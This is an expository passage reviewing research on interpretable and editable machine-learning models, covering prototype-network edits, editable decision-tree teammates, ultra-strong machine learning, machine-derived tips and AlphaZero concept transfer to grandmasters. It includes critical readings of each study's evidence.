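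Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid retraining by letting the user choose among many models of about equal quality. They keep the prototypes fixed and look for all sets of weights whose error on the training data stays below a limit. The error is roughly quadratic near the best weights, so the acceptable sets fill an ellipsoid, which a computer can search in seconds.

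Take just two prototypes whose best weights are 2 and 1, and let *u* and *v* be changes to those weights. Suppose that

error ≈ 0.20 + 0.02(*u* + *v*)² + 0.005(*u* − *v*)²

and that the limit is 0.27. Removing the first prototype means setting *u* to −2. If the other weight stays the same, the error is 0.30, which is too high. If the other weight rises from 1 to 2.2, the error is 0.264, and the removal is acceptable. When no adjustment keeps the error below the limit, the program tells the user that the prototype can't go.

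To test this with people, Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training pictures of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species. The network learned to recognise some birds by their squares. The researchers then asked 31 lay people to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. Participants removed 81 on average and took 34 minutes, including about two minutes of computing. Accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points. Setting the same weights to zero would have lowered it by 6.4 points, and an earlier correction tool took 94 minutes of computing to make the same removals.

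The participants knew what to look for, and the coloured squares were easy to see. The study shows that lay people can repair a model quickly once somebody has identified the problem. It did not test whether they could find an unknown flaw or would make better decisions with the repaired model.

In a second trial, the researchers themselves edited a model that classifies skin lesions. Ten of its 21 prototypes looked irrelevant or redundant. They removed nine, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program blocked the removal of the tenth. When they forced its removal and removed the other nine again, accuracy dropped to 57.9%.

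Donnelly and colleagues present the refusal as protection against unreasonable edits. That may be right, but the prototype did not seem to focus on the lesion, so the model could also have been relying on a shortcut present in both the training and test images. The program guarantees accuracy only on data like those it was trained on. The same safeguard might have prevented a doctor from removing the effect of asthma from a model trained on the pneumonia records, because asthma does predict who died in those hospitals.

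### Teammates with readable rules

Some AI systems act alongside a person instead of giving advice. A decision tree can control such a system, for example with the rule "if the pot is full, fetch a dish; otherwise fetch an onion". The person can read the tree to see what the system will do, and in some versions she can rewrite the tree.

Reading a model without changing it has had mixed results. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) used the building game Minecraft in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*. First, 48 people watched a person and a robot at work and answered questions about them. Both the robot's full decision tree and a short text about what it was doing helped them understand its decisions, but only the tree helped them predict what it would do next.

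Then 30 other people built a house with the robot as fast as they could. Novices finished sooner with the short text than with no explanation, but not with the tree. Experts were slower with explanations than without. Paleja and colleagues think experts already expected the robot to behave sensibly, so reading about it only took up their attention. They divided participants into 13 novices and 17 experts after seeing how fast each built a house alone, so the difference between the groups needs to be confirmed in a larger study. Participants rated the robot as more intelligent when they could see its tree, even though the tree did not speed up their work.

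Nobody could edit these trees, which the researchers had written by hand. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) argues that the results may therefore not carry over to learned behaviour.

Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, tested a tree that was both learned and editable. Fifty people played Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup, for four rounds in each of two kitchens. They were divided into five groups of ten:

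- One group could rewrite the partner's tree between rounds, changing its conditions and actions or adding new branches.
- In another, the partner adjusted its own tree after each round and then showed it.
- A third group could look at a tree that never changed.
- A fourth had the same unchanging partner but could not see its tree.
- The last group played with a neural network.

In a kitchen where the cooks could work separately or together, people who rewrote the tree scored higher than people who could only look at it, and those who could only look did no better than people who never saw it. In a kitchen where a barrier forced the cooks to pass ingredients to each other, rewriting the tree brought no clear gain, and the neural network outperformed every kind of tree.

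The network started out stronger because the training method for trees produced weaker players. With simulated partners in the first kitchen, the network had averaged 295 points and the tree 171. People who rewrote the tree narrowed the gap enough that the remaining difference was not statistically significant, though with ten people per group, this is weak evidence that the two performed equally well. Every group scored well below the 408 points that two simple scripted cooks earned by sharing ingredients.

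Some participants may have written most of the partner's behaviour themselves instead of correcting what it had learned, because the learned trees had only two or three end points and participants could expand them to 16. People who already knew decision trees improved more, and ratings of the editing screen ranged from good to poor. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) instead uses a language model to write a tree for the same game and revise it based on the score. This could spare people the programming, but the human partner no longer decides what to change.

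### The editor's own mistakes

A wrong edit to a model affects every patient it assesses afterwards, not just the one patient affected when a doctor wrongly overrules it. Using expert knowledge also lowered performance on the pneumonia data. For the original project, medical experts had divided age and other measurements into ranges that made clinical sense, such as 40 to 54 years. When Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on these ranges instead of the exact values, its AUC fell by about 0.01, losing most of its lead over logistic regression.

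In the model's age curve, risk jumps at 67 and again at 86, then falls above 100. Caruana and colleagues think the jump at 67 may be real, since retirement can change people's activity and health insurance. They are unsure about the jump at 86, where doctors may start to treat patients differently. The fall above 100 is probably due to having so few patients that old. Many people editing the model would be tempted to smooth the whole curve, which would probably remove one error but might also erase a real effect.

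The asthma edit is easier to defend because doctors could explain how the misleading pattern arose, using knowledge that was not in the model. Without such an explanation, it makes sense to check first whether the pattern appears in another set of patients, as Caruana and colleagues suggest for the jump at 86. If it does, the person's beliefs may need correcting.

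## Can people learn from rules that a machine has learned?

If a pattern that an expert finds implausible recurs across different sets of patients, the expert may have something to learn from the model. Rules seem well suited to teaching because people can read, remember and apply them without a computer. The onboarding lessons of Mozannar and colleagues taught people when an AI errs, but other researchers have tried to teach the task itself. Short rules and tips have sometimes worked. Longer explanations have mostly done no better than practice alone, and in one experiment they made people worse at the task.

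### Weak, strong and ultra-strong learning

In 1988, Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, proposed three standards for a learning system. A system meets the weak standard if it predicts better as it gets more data. To meet the strong standard, it must also output what it has learned in symbolic form. To meet the ultra-strong standard, it must also teach this knowledge to people so that they perform better than they would after studying the training data alone.

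Later definitions of machine learning kept only predictive accuracy, which is easier to measure than readability. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) proposed a way to measure both, modelled on school reading tests. They define how comprehensible a set of rules is to a group of people as the group's mean accuracy on new cases after its members have studied the rules briefly, without looking at them again.

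Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turned Michie's comparison into a formula:

explanatory effect = mean score of people taught by the machine − mean score of people who study the examples alone

If the taught group gets 70% of new cases right and the self-learners get 60%, the effect is 10 percentage points. A negative effect means that the explanation did harm. Self-learners are essential to the comparison because people also improve through practice. A student who studies 100 labelled X-rays will get better at reading X-rays, so a machine's lesson has to produce a larger improvement than practice alone.

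### How a program can learn "grandparent"

Most attempts to meet the ultra-strong standard use inductive logic programming. The machine starts with known facts, some examples of a relation and some counterexamples. It searches for a logic program, a set of if-then rules, that, together with the facts, implies every example and no counterexample.

Suppose Tom and Mary are Ann's parents, Max and Ann are Leo's parents, and Leo is Eve's father. The learner receives data on who is whose father or mother. It also receives examples of an unnamed relation *p*, which holds between Tom and Leo, Mary and Leo, Max and Eve, and Ann and Eve, but not between Tom and Ann or Tom and Eve.

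It might first try the rule "*p*(A, C) if father(A, B) and father(B, C)". This works for Max and Eve but misses Tom and Leo, because Ann is Leo's mother. Covering every combination of fathers and mothers would take four such rules. The learner can manage with three if it invents a helper relation, *q*:

- *p*(A, C) if *q*(A, B) and *q*(B, C)
- *q*(A, B) if father(A, B)
- *q*(A, B) if mother(A, B)

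A person can recognise *q* as "parent" and *p* as "grandparent". The program correctly excludes Tom and Ann, who are one generation apart, and Tom and Eve, who are three apart. It also works for any other family. The helper relation saves more rules when learning great-grandparents, which takes eight rules without it but still only three with it.

### A concept that students could apply but not discover

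Muggleton and colleagues tested the ultra-strong standard by disguising the grandparent problem as fictitious chemistry. A learning system called Metagol found the rules from a few examples. The researchers then randomly divided 43 cognitive-science students who knew logic programming into two groups.

One group of 22 students first tried to work out the concept from the same examples, and only one wrote correct rules. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases, then 5.24 on an equivalent test after reading Metagol's rules. The second group, of 21, did an unrelated task instead and then read the rules. They averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

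The fairest estimate of the explanatory effect compares 4.33 with 1.76, since neither group had already taken a test. The difference is about 37 percentage points. The researchers left out the student who solved the problem unaided, whose inclusion would raise 1.76 to about 2.0. Muggleton and colleagues call the result the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning.

The effect is large, but the comparison is with self-learners who scored poorly. Five of the seven questions asked whether the relation held between two given items, so guessing at those would give 2.5 right answers on average. The self-learners' mean of 1.76 suggests that many gave up or answered "don't know", and only 13 of the 22 tried to write down a rule. The experiment shows that people can apply a rule they could not find in a few minutes, but not how the rule would compare with longer practice or with feedback.

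### What makes a set of rules readable

In another experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, students understood programs better when the programs used familiar words. The 78 students read programs for four family relations and answered seven questions about each. Some saw the words "father" and "mother", and others saw meaningless labels instead. The students could see each program again when the questions began, so the test measured reading more than memory.

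Students who correctly named a relation also scored higher. For the grandparent program, they averaged 6.56 out of 7, compared with 5.04 for those who gave a wrong name. In a pilot study at Imperial College London, some students wrote names beside the rules unprompted. But asking students to name the relation before they answered the questions did not raise their scores. Finding the right name may therefore be a sign of understanding more than a cause of it.

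A shorter program is not always easier to read. The helper relation *q* did not help overall, although it may have helped with great-grandparents when the labels were meaningless (p = 0.09). The hardest program, for "ancestor", was short, but only 32 of the 78 students named it correctly. It is recursive, meaning that it refers to itself, because it defines an ancestor as either a parent or a parent of an ancestor.

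How the rules depend on each other also matters. In a decision list, such as the one CORELS produces, each rule applies only if no rule above it does, so a reader must keep the earlier rules in mind. In a decision set, each rule can be read on its own. Muggleton and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec in which people described a model's categories three times as accurately from a decision set as from a list, and in fewer words.

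Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, want rules to use only terms that have a meaning in the reader's field. They object to formulas that add unlike quantities, such as blood pressure and temperature, because the sum means nothing to a doctor. The bicycle network's inequality *a* + 1.2*d* > 9 has the same fault, since it adds years to kilometres. They propose replacing such formulas with a series of steps. The bicycle rule then becomes statements that a mechanic can compare with experience: for a three-year-old bicycle, the network forecasts a breakdown beyond 500 km since the last service, and for a six-year-old one beyond 250 km.

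Using steps produces many rules, so Kovalerchuk and colleagues suggest showing a reader only the step that applies to the current case. They would also make a long branch of a decision tree easier to follow by grouping related measurements and replacing exact thresholds with words such as "large" and "small". This makes the rules less precise, so a doctor may know that high blood pressure matters without knowing where "high" begins.

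They also distinguish between understanding a rule and accepting it. An expert may know exactly how to apply a rule but see no reason why it should be true. Doctors were in this position with the rule about asthma and pneumonia until they thought of intensive care. A student who learns a rule without seeing why it should be true can use it on similar cases but cannot tell when it will stop working.

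### When an explanation helps and when it harms

A rule that people can read may not help them learn. Ai and colleagues tested this with a disguised version of noughts and crosses, because most people already play the ordinary game well. Their Island Game has nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource.

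A logic-programming system learned how to win in one, two or three of the player's own moves. The rules use the idea of a pair, meaning two of a player's marks in a winning line whose third place is empty:

- **One move:** complete a line.
- **Two moves:** create two pairs while leaving the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one of them.
- **Three moves:** create one pair, which the opponent has to block, and then reach a position with a win in two moves.

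Participants answered 15 questions, trained on nine more and then answered another 15. During training, everyone found out which of two moves was right. The taught group also saw explanations, in words and pictures, of why one move worked and the other did not. These were generated from the learned rules with some manual adjustment. Ai and colleagues recruited 90 people online and analysed 58 whose first scores were close to average, 29 in each group.

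| Positions the player can win in | Rule short enough to take in? | Saves mental effort? | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | yes | no | no detectable difference |
| Two moves | yes | yes | better than self-learners (p = 0.028) |
| Three moves | no | yes | scores fell after training (p = 0.005) |

The two middle columns represent what Ai and colleagues call the cognitive window. One bound concerns learning the rules. They treat a learner as someone searching through possible programs, and predict harm if the number of possibilities exceeds

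*B* = *m*ⁿ × *p*^((1 + *j*)*n*),

where *n* is the largest number of rules that everyone in the group can take in, *m* is the number of templates for a rule, *p* is the number of basic relations, and *j* is the most conditions a rule can have. In the game, *m* is 4, *p* is 2 and *j* is 2, so each extra rule multiplies the possibilities by 32. Two rules allow 1,024 programs and four allow about a million. The three-move strategy takes seven rules when written out in full, which allows about 34 billion.

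The other bound is that an explanation should bring no benefit unless applying it takes less mental effort than solving the problem with the minimum knowledge of the game. Ai and colleagues estimate effort by counting the symbols a person must keep in mind at each step. A board counts as ten, one for each of its nine squares and one for the board as a whole. The one-move rule saves no effort, because it amounts to looking for a winning move. Counting pairs saves effort in two-move positions, where a player would otherwise have to consider the opponent's replies.

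According to Ai and colleagues, the three-move explanation did harm because people learned only part of it. A player who remembers "create one pair" but forgets what must follow could easily attack too early. This fits participants' written accounts, none of which described the three-move strategy well.

The window is a sensible explanation of these results, but the experiment does not test it independently, because Ai and colleagues used the written accounts to estimate that the online participants could take in two rules and a group of students could take in four, then used these limits to explain the scores. A stronger test would set the limits first and predict the results of a new task. After a standard correction for testing three kinds of position, the harm would remain statistically significant, but the benefit for two-move positions would not. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts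 and crosses found no consistent effect, and the student sample included only nine people with scores close to average, two of them self-learners.

### Teaching the parts in the right order

If a strategy has too many rules to learn at once, a teacher can start with part of it. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tried this with merge sort, a method that sorts a long row by repeatedly merging shorter sorted ones. To merge the rows (3, 8) and (5, 6), a person compares the first number in each and takes the smaller, 3. She then compares 8 with 5 and takes 5, then 8 with 6 and takes 6, and puts the remaining 8 at the end.

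Participants worked with pictures of fruit whose weights they could compare only on a balance. Some learned to merge before they practised sorting, and others did the reverse. About half of each group also saw explanations of merging, which were generated from rules that a machine had learned. Everyone finished with a sorting test. The researchers analysed results from the 79 of 124 participants whose scores on a reasoning test were close to average.

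Each answer's score was its rank correlation with the correct order. In a row of six, swapping two neighbours reduces the score from 1 to 0.94. A perfectly reversed row is an exception and gets 0.5, because the person may have sorted correctly but forgotten the direction.

People who learned merging first sorted better (p = 0.001). The explanations made no detectable difference to merging or sorting. Ai and colleagues had expected no benefit for merging, because the learned rule took as much effort to apply as the simplest solution. The effect of order is uncertain, because people who learned merging first practised sorting just before the final sorting test, whereas the others had lessons on merging between their sorting practice and the test. The researchers acknowledge that such timing effects are hard to rule out.

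Ai and colleagues also compared the order in which people weighed the fruits with 24 versions of standard sorting algorithms. Among the 20 people who learned merging first and saw explanations, seven used something like quicksort, an efficient algorithm, at least once in training, and 13 did so in the test. They take this as evidence that people adopted a better strategy, but the training had four sorting problems and the test had eight, so people had twice as many chances to use quicksort. The share of the group's attempts that resembled quicksort rose only from 17.5% in training to 23.8% in the test.

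### Finding faults in circuits

In the game and sorting experiments, experts designed templates for translating learned programs into ordinary language. Language models could do this translation for any subject with little human effort. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether people learn from explanations produced this way.

The lesson was how to choose an informative test, a skill that should carry over from one subject to another. Participants saw electrical circuits in which a bulb had gone out because exactly one component, called a gate, was faulty. They could supply power at a test point partway along. If the bulb lit up, the fault was before that point; otherwise it was after. The best test rules out as many gates as possible whatever the outcome.

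A logic-programming system called Hopper learned this strategy in five stages, from working out which gates depend on a test point to finding the most balanced test. Two language models specialising in code then described the learned programs, and a third combined their descriptions into an explanation. Three models, including two that had helped write the explanations, graded them. The researchers checked the top quarter by hand and chose one explanation for each of three lessons.

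The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group had no explanations, one read explanations written by the language models, and one read short explanations written by experts. Everyone practised and saw visual feedback, and the two groups with explanations also saw highlighting. Participants then chose the first test in 15 new problems. Five involved circuits, five finding a blockage in a system of water pipes, and five searching for a number in an ordered list.

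#### The score

Each choice earned a score for the information it could be expected to provide. If *p* is the share of possible faults in the smaller of the two groups that a test creates, the information in bits is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

Suppose any one of eight gates in a row could be faulty. A test in the middle splits them 4 and 4, so *p* is 1/2 and *H* is 1 bit. Either result halves the number of possible faulty gates. A test after the first gate splits them 1 and 7, so *p* is 1/8 and *H* is 0.125 × 3 + 0.875 × 0.193, or about 0.54 bits. This test identifies the fault immediately one time in eight, but otherwise leaves seven possibilities.

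Some problems had no perfectly balanced test, so the researchers divided each test's score by the highest score possible on that problem. If the best test splits the gates 3 and 5, its 0.95 bits become a score of 1, and the 1–7 test scores 0.54/0.95 = 0.57.

Poor choices can still score well on this scale. In a row of eight gates with a test point between every two neighbours, someone who chose at random would average 0.80. The circuits in the trial also had branches, where random choices may score lower. Even so, the lessons may have had little room to raise people's scores.

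#### The results

The researchers recruited 150 people and excluded six who were very slow. Of the 144 who remained, 40 learned by themselves, 62 read the machine-written explanations and 42 read the expert ones. The planned analysis found no significant difference between the groups on circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). The machine-written explanations therefore did not meet the ultra-strong standard, and neither did the expert ones for participants as a whole.

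Ai and colleagues then looked separately at the 56 people who had done best on the first trial. On circuits, those with expert explanations scored higher than self-learners (p = 0.046) and than those with machine-written explanations (p = 0.038). Both differences were large, at about one standard deviation. The machine-written explanations again gave no advantage over self-learning.

This benefit needs confirmation in a new experiment. The 56 participants were divided among three groups, so each group had fewer than 20 people on average. For lists, the advantage appeared among strong starters who spent longer reading, but for water pipes it appeared among those who read quickly, and only on difficult problems. With so many ways to divide the participants, a few p-values just below 0.05 are not surprising. The first trial also seems to have come after the lessons, so the explanations could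 have affected who counted as a strong starter.

#### Why the longer explanations may have failed

The expert explanation for the third lesson used 38 words to tell people to note the sizes of the two groups for each test and choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The machine-written version used more than 300 words to give the same advice. It introduced four named procedures, including a "Circuit Divider" and a "Group Size Calculator", and explained how to use each one. Ai and colleagues conclude that such text demands too much effort for a fairly simple task, as the cognitive window would predict.

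Besides differing in length from the expert text, the machine-written text for the second lesson seems to reverse a relation. Suppose that gates 1 and 2 both feed gate 3, which feeds the bulb, and that the test point is on the cable from gate 1 to gate 3. If power at that point lights the bulb, gate 1 must be faulty and the other two must work. Readers of the expert text look for gates whose current all flows through the test point, and correctly identify gate 1. Readers of the machine-written text look for gates that get their power only from the test point. They find none, because gate 3 also needs gate 2, so they would still suspect all three gates. The researchers had selected this text as a correct account of the strategy, but an error of this kind could explain its failure just as well as its length does.

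The language models' grades were a poor guide to how well an explanation teaches. The graders rated the machine-written explanations above the templates that had helped people in some of the earlier experiments, and criticised the templates for lacking depth and context. They also gave grades of 8, 6 and 9 to an explanation with a fundamental error. But the trial does not fully establish that they rate long explanations above better short ones, because the graders used the short expert texts as model answers and apparently did not grade them. The models that wrote the explanations, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025, so current models might avoid the errors. They would still need instructions to be brief, and their explanations would need to be tested with people to see whether they helped.

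### One good tip

A machine can give people advice that is much shorter than a full strategy. In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) used data on how people played a game to find the single piece of advice that would help them most. In the game, a player manages a chef, a sous-chef and a server, who have to make four burgers in as few time steps as possible. Each burger needs chopping, cooking and plating, and the workers differ in how fast they do each job. The player sometimes has to leave a worker idle until a more suitable job comes up.

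The algorithm first works out the best possible play. For every decision in the recorded games, it then calculates how many steps the player would have saved by following a given tip and playing perfectly afterwards. It adds up these savings for each candidate tip and picks the tip with the largest total, which may correct a less common mistake. For example, if 90 players in 100 make a mistake that adds half a step, correcting it saves 45 steps in total, but if 40 make a mistake that adds three steps, correcting that one saves 120.

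To test the tips, the researchers randomly assigned new players to four groups. One group saw no tip, one saw the algorithm's tip, and one saw the tip that experienced players had recommended most often. The last group saw a tip from a simpler algorithm, which imitated frequent moves in perfect play regardless of how much they mattered.

With all three workers available, 1,317 people played three rounds. Players who saw the algorithm's tip, "Chef should never plate", finished the last round in 22.5 steps on average, significantly faster than every other group. Of these players, 35% achieved the minimum of 20 steps, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups. Experienced players had recommended "Strategically leave some workers idle", which is true but does not specify which workers or when.

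In the harder second version, the chef left after two rounds, and the 1,011 players played four more with only the sous-chef and the server. The algorithm's tip was now "Server should cook twice". Players who saw it did as well in their first round without the chef as players with no tip did in their fourth. In the last round, 19% of them finished in the minimum of 34 steps, compared with less than 1% in every other group. The simpler algorithm's tip, "Sous-chef should plate twice", made people slower than no tip.

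Many players hesitated to follow the best tip, because the server is slow at cooking and they had just learned not to let the server cook. More people followed the experienced players' advice, "Server should cook once", which was closer to the best strategy but still wrong. Compliance with every tip rose from round to round. Bastani and colleagues suggest that people came to understand a tip's purpose as they gained experience.

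The experiment is large, and the gains are clear. But players had the tip in every round it applied to, and nobody had to play without it afterwards or use it in a different kitchen. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of lasting learning than a test on new problems would be. The method also works only for tasks where a computer can find the best play, which rules out many real ones. Still, players who reached 34 steps had to find the rest of the plan themselves, because the tip "Server should cook twice" settles only two of the 12 jobs involved in making four burgers.

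## Can people learn what a neural network knows when it has no rules to show?

An algorithm can produce a tip such as "Server should cook twice" because it already works with named workers and jobs. A neural network that plays chess contains only activations and weights, with no such terms. People can still study what it does, and there is some evidence that experts learn from this. Four chess grandmasters improved after seeing examples of concepts from a network, and professional Go players improved after programs overtook them, although neither case shows exactly what the players learned.

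The chess network belongs to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although it was not trained on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that someone can use to solve a task and teach to someone else.

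### A concept as a direction

For each chess position, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues searched produces 16,384 of them. The list marks a point in a space with one dimension per activation, and a concept is a direction in that space, written as a list of weights, *v*. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a number for how strongly the position shows the concept.

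To find *v* without knowing what to look for, the method uses AlphaZero's search. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on one. Schut and colleagues compare this chosen line of play with worse lines from the same search, and require that

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every step *t*,

where *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the activations after *t* moves of the chosen line and the worse one. If a plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reverse the inequality. Many lists of weights can meet these conditions. The method takes the one with the smallest L1 norm, which is the sum of the weights' sizes, ignoring minus signs. This tends to set most of the weights to zero.

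A hypothetical layer with three activations shows the effect. The conditions as printed also allow a list of zeros, so suppose the chosen line must lead by at least 1.

| | Chosen line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | (4, 3, 1) | (2, 2, 2) | (2, 1, −1) |
| After two moves | (5, 1, 3) | (3, 2, 2) | (2, −1, 1) |

The conditions are 2*v*₁ + *v*₂ − *v*₃ ≥ 1 and 2*v*₁ − *v*₂ + *v*₃ ≥ 1. The weights (0.5, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0, 0) both meet them, with L1 norms of 0.7 and 0.5. No norm can be smaller than 0.5, because adding the conditions gives 4*v*₁ ≥ 2. The method therefore keeps the first activation, which is higher throughout the chosen line, and drops the other two, each of which is higher in one line after the first move and higher in the other line after the second.

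### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

Most directions found this way are useless for teaching. Some represent ideas that every strong player knows, and others fit only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore applied two filters.

The first tests whether another network can learn the concept. The researchers look for more positions, called prototypes, in which the same direction separates AlphaZero's chosen line from worse ones. The student is a version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training, that picks the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers train it on some of the prototypes and test it on the rest. For comparison, they also train a student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

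Students learned much faster from the prototypes than AlphaZero had by self-play. After 50 passes through a small set, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps. Requiring the student to start below 20% removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and extracted a set of basic directions from each group of games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's set could reproduce it more accurately than the human set, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, and fewer than two in a hundred of the original candidates passed both filters.

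A concept can pass the novelty filter and count as new just because grandmasters rarely play positions that call for it, even if they would understand it immediately. The researchers also tried to avoid simple ideas by searching positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, so it would be expected to score about 61% in a match between them.

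### Four grandmasters

In one puzzle from this process, the grandmaster developed White's bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero's line puts the bishop on g5 first, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. This seemingly wasteful detour leaves Black's king weaker because the pawn has advanced. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. White would be losing after that exchange if the pawn were not on h6.

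Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, for a study in three phases:

1. Each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts.
2. They studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's lines of play.
3. They tried to solve new puzzles that used the same concepts.

Puzzles were randomly assigned to the first or third phase. Nobody told the grandmasters which puzzles belonged together or described the concepts to them. The grandmasters worked at home, with time limits of two hours, one hour and two hours for the three phases, according to the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023).

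| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

(The published paper prints the last score as 7 of 15, which would be 47%, but the gain of six percentage points that it reports matches the preprint's 44%.)

All four grandmasters improved, and the total number of puzzles they solved rose from 13 to 24. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two, so there is no sign that they learned several of the concepts. The grandmaster tested on the concept behind the bishop detour solved none of four puzzles at first and two of four afterwards.

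Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which is too small to match their own counts. They found eight rises, three ties and two falls, adding up to 11 extra puzzles, which gives a standard error of at least 0.32 if each concept is an independent test. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still decent evidence of improvement. A simpler test gives weaker evidence. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. One grandmaster also accounts for five of the 11 extra puzzles.

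I think the lack of a comparison group matters more. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player may realise that they are often slow, odd-looking moves and start looking for such moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level look for hidden ideas all the time. That may be so, but their test with networks included the comparison that the human study needs. Some grandmasters could study random positions from AlphaZero's games in the second phase. If they improved as much as the others, the players would be learning AlphaZero's general style rather than particular concepts.

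"Solved" also means that the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is strong enough to make this a reasonable standard, but a person who plays the first move of a plan also has to find the rest, against the clock. The preprint includes a case in which AlphaZero's move was the wrong one in practice for a human player. The study didn't test whether the grandmasters won more games afterwards. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems fair.

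### Does teaching need symbols?

AlphaZero's lessons lacked the symbolic form that Michie's ultra-strong standard requires, and the researchers struggled to put its concepts into words. Their best label for one was "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would not help anyone choose a move. If the improvement is real, people can learn from a generalisation that nobody has stated as a rule.

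The lessons from AlphaZero do not show that symbols are unnecessary, because they consisted of lines of play in chess notation, an unusually discrete and unambiguous language. AlphaZero and the grandmasters share a board, pieces and rules, whereas a radiologist looking at a heat map has much less to go on. The grandmasters may also have made rules of their own. One gave a symbolic explanation of a queen move, saying it was useful because it stopped a knight from reaching a certain square and protected a pawn.

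The learners were also unusual, because a world champion already has the ideas needed to build a new one, while a club player shown the same puzzles might see only strange moves. Rules may be more useful to people who can't work out the reasons for themselves, although the trials of taught rules suggest that the rules have to be short.

When people are taught by example, there is also no way to check what they have picked up. A teacher can ask a student to repeat a rule, but two grandmasters taught with the same puzzles might solve a new one for different reasons, and neither could pass the concept on except by showing someone the puzzles. To find out how much this matters, researchers could take a rule that a machine has learned, teach it to some people in words and to others only through examples, and test both groups on new problems.

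### Where human concepts fade

Naming a network's concepts would be easier if they matched human ones. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (NeurIPS 2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues examined a different chess network, which has 18 layers and plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They chose six human concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge). They trained simple programs, called probes, to detect whether a position showed a given concept from the activations in a given layer. One of their three probes adapted the L1 method from the AlphaZero study.

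In the early layers, that probe was right about 80–85% of the time for well-defined concepts. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%, not much better than guessing. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's representations become more alien as they become more useful for winning.

A less dramatic explanation is that the early layers still hold something close to a description of the board, and that the last layers need to hold only what determines the move. From a description of the board, a probe can calculate who controls the centre, whether or not the network uses that fact. A probe's failure in the last layers shows only that the concept is hard to read there with a simple method, which doesn't mean that something alien has replaced it. Still, the result fits the decision by Schut and colleagues to search AlphaZero's later layers for concepts that people lack.

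Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places so that memorised openings are useless. The L1 probe's accuracy on knight outposts fell from 84% to 72%. They report drops of 10–20%, but their table shows falls of 1 to 12 percentage points across the three probes. They interpret the drops as a sign that the network memorised patterns instead of learning principles. However, they had trained the probes on ordinary chess, so the probes themselves may account for some of the drop.

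### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, and human players have been learning from such programs since then. Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) had earlier proposed a measure of this kind, the "Human-AI Gap". If the program estimates a 56% chance of winning after its own best move and 52% after the player's move, the gap is four percentage points. The gap shrinks as the player improves. The program has to be stronger than the players, because a program of equal strength could not identify a move better than its own.

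Scientific American reports that the quality of human Go play stayed about the same for 66 years, then began to improve after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Players also started to introduce new moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, new moves had on average contributed less to good play than familiar ones.

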